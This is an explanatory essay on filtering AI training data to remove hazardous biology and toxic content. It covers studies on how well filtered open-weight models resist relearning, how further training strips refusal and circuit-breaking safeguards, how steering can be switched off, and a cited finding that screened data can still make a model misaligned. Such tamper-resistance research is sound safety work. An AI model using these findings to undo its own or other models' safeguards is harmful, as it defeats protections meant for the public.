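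Even a good classifier removes a lot of harmless text, because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous, and the classifier catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest. The developer removes 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and 50 hazardous ones remain. A lower cut-off for flagging documents would catch more of those 50 but remove more harmless text, much of it probably ordinary biology and chemistry.

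Developers more often teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests than they filter its training data. The model still has the knowledge, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the argument that refusal training often adds only a "wrapper" around it. The wrapper is especially weak in an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and train further. EleutherAI led the main study of filtering, and its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, explains that filtering is appealing because a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses.

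### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). They tried filtering the training data to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. A list of keywords cleared about 92 percent of the documents with little computation, and a classifier could then judge the rest. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, 8 to 9 percent of the total.

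The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In another version of the test, the models rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

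O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on biology papers related to biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best existing safeguards could withstand. One of these safeguards, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It quickly stopped working even after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

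The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think finding good training material would be harder. The harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the missing information alone explains why the filtered models relearned so slowly.

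Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given in a prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the summary was included. Circuit breaking helped because it also disrupted the models' use of supplied text. Using both safeguards gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

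O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for hazardous information doesn't need the model to find it. This is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may find a technical paper and still need help understanding it.

The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, hoping to confuse the models. This often raised the filtered models' test scores instead. They suspect the invented documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

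### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic reported a more modest result in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because random guessing would score 25 percent:

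(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The filtered model got 29 fewer questions right out of every 1,000. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much filtering would remove from a more capable model. Filtering did not significantly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, science, code or prose.

The study also shows how hard it is to choose a classifier. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write hazardous and harmless ones. On these, a large model following written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, while a small model trained on examples scored 0.94. But on real pretraining data, the small classifier worked best alone. When the researchers used the large model to double-check its choices, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions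 than one trained without any filtering. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its score on artificial examples, and may only discover that it has failed after an expensive training run.

### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. An article about water-saving farms could then lose a passage on food poisoning and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

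The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answered a health question by writing that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They also lost a little knowledge of biology but kept their other knowledge.

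Rathi and Radford found that their best filtering method, removing medical tokens from the training data, made it easier to teach a model which questions to refuse. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. Token filtering would be less useful to a developer who wants finer distinctions, because the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

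Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter cut-off can compensate, but the model then loses more of its general knowledge. That loss may also grow with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which is about text quality and not safety, concludes that with enough computing power, training on unfiltered data can work best.

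*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to rely less on labels. The developer leaves the hazardous text in the training data, but steers what the model learns from it into a chosen set of weights and can then delete those weights. Unlabelled hazardous text tends to affect the same weights. One such method still worked when developers had found only half of the hazardous examples, whereas an ordinary filter would fail because it would leave the other half in the data.

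### Will it work in larger models?

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Larger models also needed less further training, as a share of their pretraining, to relearn medicine.

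Estimates of how long the effect of filtering lasts vary widely. *DETER* (2026) found that a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of further training to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. When the developers also pushed the model away from medical text during pretraining, it needed about 2.1 million. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

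The experiments differ in subject, model size and what they measure. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, while *DETER* measured how well the model predicted the next word. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer a medical question. If so, *DETER*'s figure of 300 million tokens understates how long a model would remain ignorant of the facts, which is a reason not to treat it as a general result.

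### Can a model work out what was removed?

A filter can remove every document that states a fact but leave enough clues to deduce it, just as a credit file that omits a borrower's sex can still reveal it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could combine such clues. They called a city "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of its distance and direction from other cities, all at least 2,000 km away. A statement that it is 16,900 km from Sydney, for example, places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Distances from a few more cities narrow the location to a single point, Paris.

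No training document named the hidden city. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it the distances again or letting it reason in writing. Across five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56 percent of the time. It could also often identify a typical food from the city's country. When the researchers included as many as 200 of the distance statements in the prompt instead of training on them, the model essentially failed, so it had apparently worked out the location during training.

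GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, but both were unreliable on harder tasks, such as working out which two arithmetic rules had produced a mixed set of answers. The training data were also unusually helpful because they contained thousands of short statements about one hidden fact. Clues to a hazardous fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to deduce anything dangerous this way.

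That conclusion is an outdated guide to current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could describe the behaviour they were being trained to show, although nobody had described it to them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data.

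Newer models can also make the deduction after training, by reasoning at length before they answer, starting from ordinary science that no developer would remove. Rathi and Radford see an advantage in this for companies that run their own models, because a model that has to work out a dangerous answer step by step gives the company's monitoring software more to detect than one that remembers it.

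### When toxic text helps

Filtering can backfire when the aim is to change how a model behaves instead of what it knows. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, until these made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. Then they tried to make each model less toxic. An automated scorer rated the models' writing from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, with higher scores for more toxic text:

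| | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

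Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic before treatment, but every treatment then worked better on it than on the clean model. *Steering* means shifting a model's internal numbers away from toxicity as it generates text. Karvonen and Marks similarly edited the internal representations of race and gender in models that screened résumés.

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions in its internal numbers, so some concepts overlap. They measure the overlap, or *entanglement*, of concept *i* as

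Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with that of something useful, and steering the model away from toxicity then damages the useful concept too. More examples should give toxicity a clearer direction of its own.

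The paper showed this directly only in a toy model with four internal dimensions and 12 patterns to represent. Adding examples of the rarest patterns reduced their overlap towards the average. The evidence from full-sized models is less direct. Simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal numbers of models trained on 4chan data, which fits the explanation but doesn't measure overlap.

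With steering, the benefit was greatest when 4chan made up about 10 percent of the training data, and it shrank beyond that. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's, so the bottom row of the table overstates the benefit of the 4chan data. Weak steering is a fairer test. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic on both sets of prompts than a clean model with medium steering, and better at predicting ordinary text. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the steering off, and would then have the more toxic of the two models.

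O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for biology but not for toxicity because technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily make up for their absence. Rudeness takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick it up almost anywhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering likewise seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked poorly for some niche scientific topics.

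Screening training data for hazardous subjects can also miss data that harms a model's behaviour in other ways. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### What developers say they filter

Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the training data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Casper and colleagues report that a later study by Wallace and others found this filtering ineffective, but they can't tell why because developers rarely disclose how much data they remove.

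The 2026 documents are not much more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the model's audiovisual data as "filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's filtering methods but doesn't specify what it removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives slightly more detail, reporting that Beam's developers removed adult content and sensitive personal data and plan to add filters for particular harms later.

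Developers of biology models are more open about what they leave out. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. These categories are easier to define than a hazardous topic in ordinary prose.

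The safety of the leading general-purpose models evidently does not depend on their lacking hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the models as highly capable in biology and chemistry, so the company relies on other safeguards. Anthropic released the same weights in two forms, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else, with extra protection against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained its classifier for dangerous biology to block fewer legitimate uses.

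Such a classifier can allow a vaccine researcher's request while blocking a dangerous one, whereas filtering the training data removes the same knowledge for everyone. This flexibility matters even more in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. But a classifier only protects a model that the company runs on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier, so developers of those models have the most to gain from filtering.
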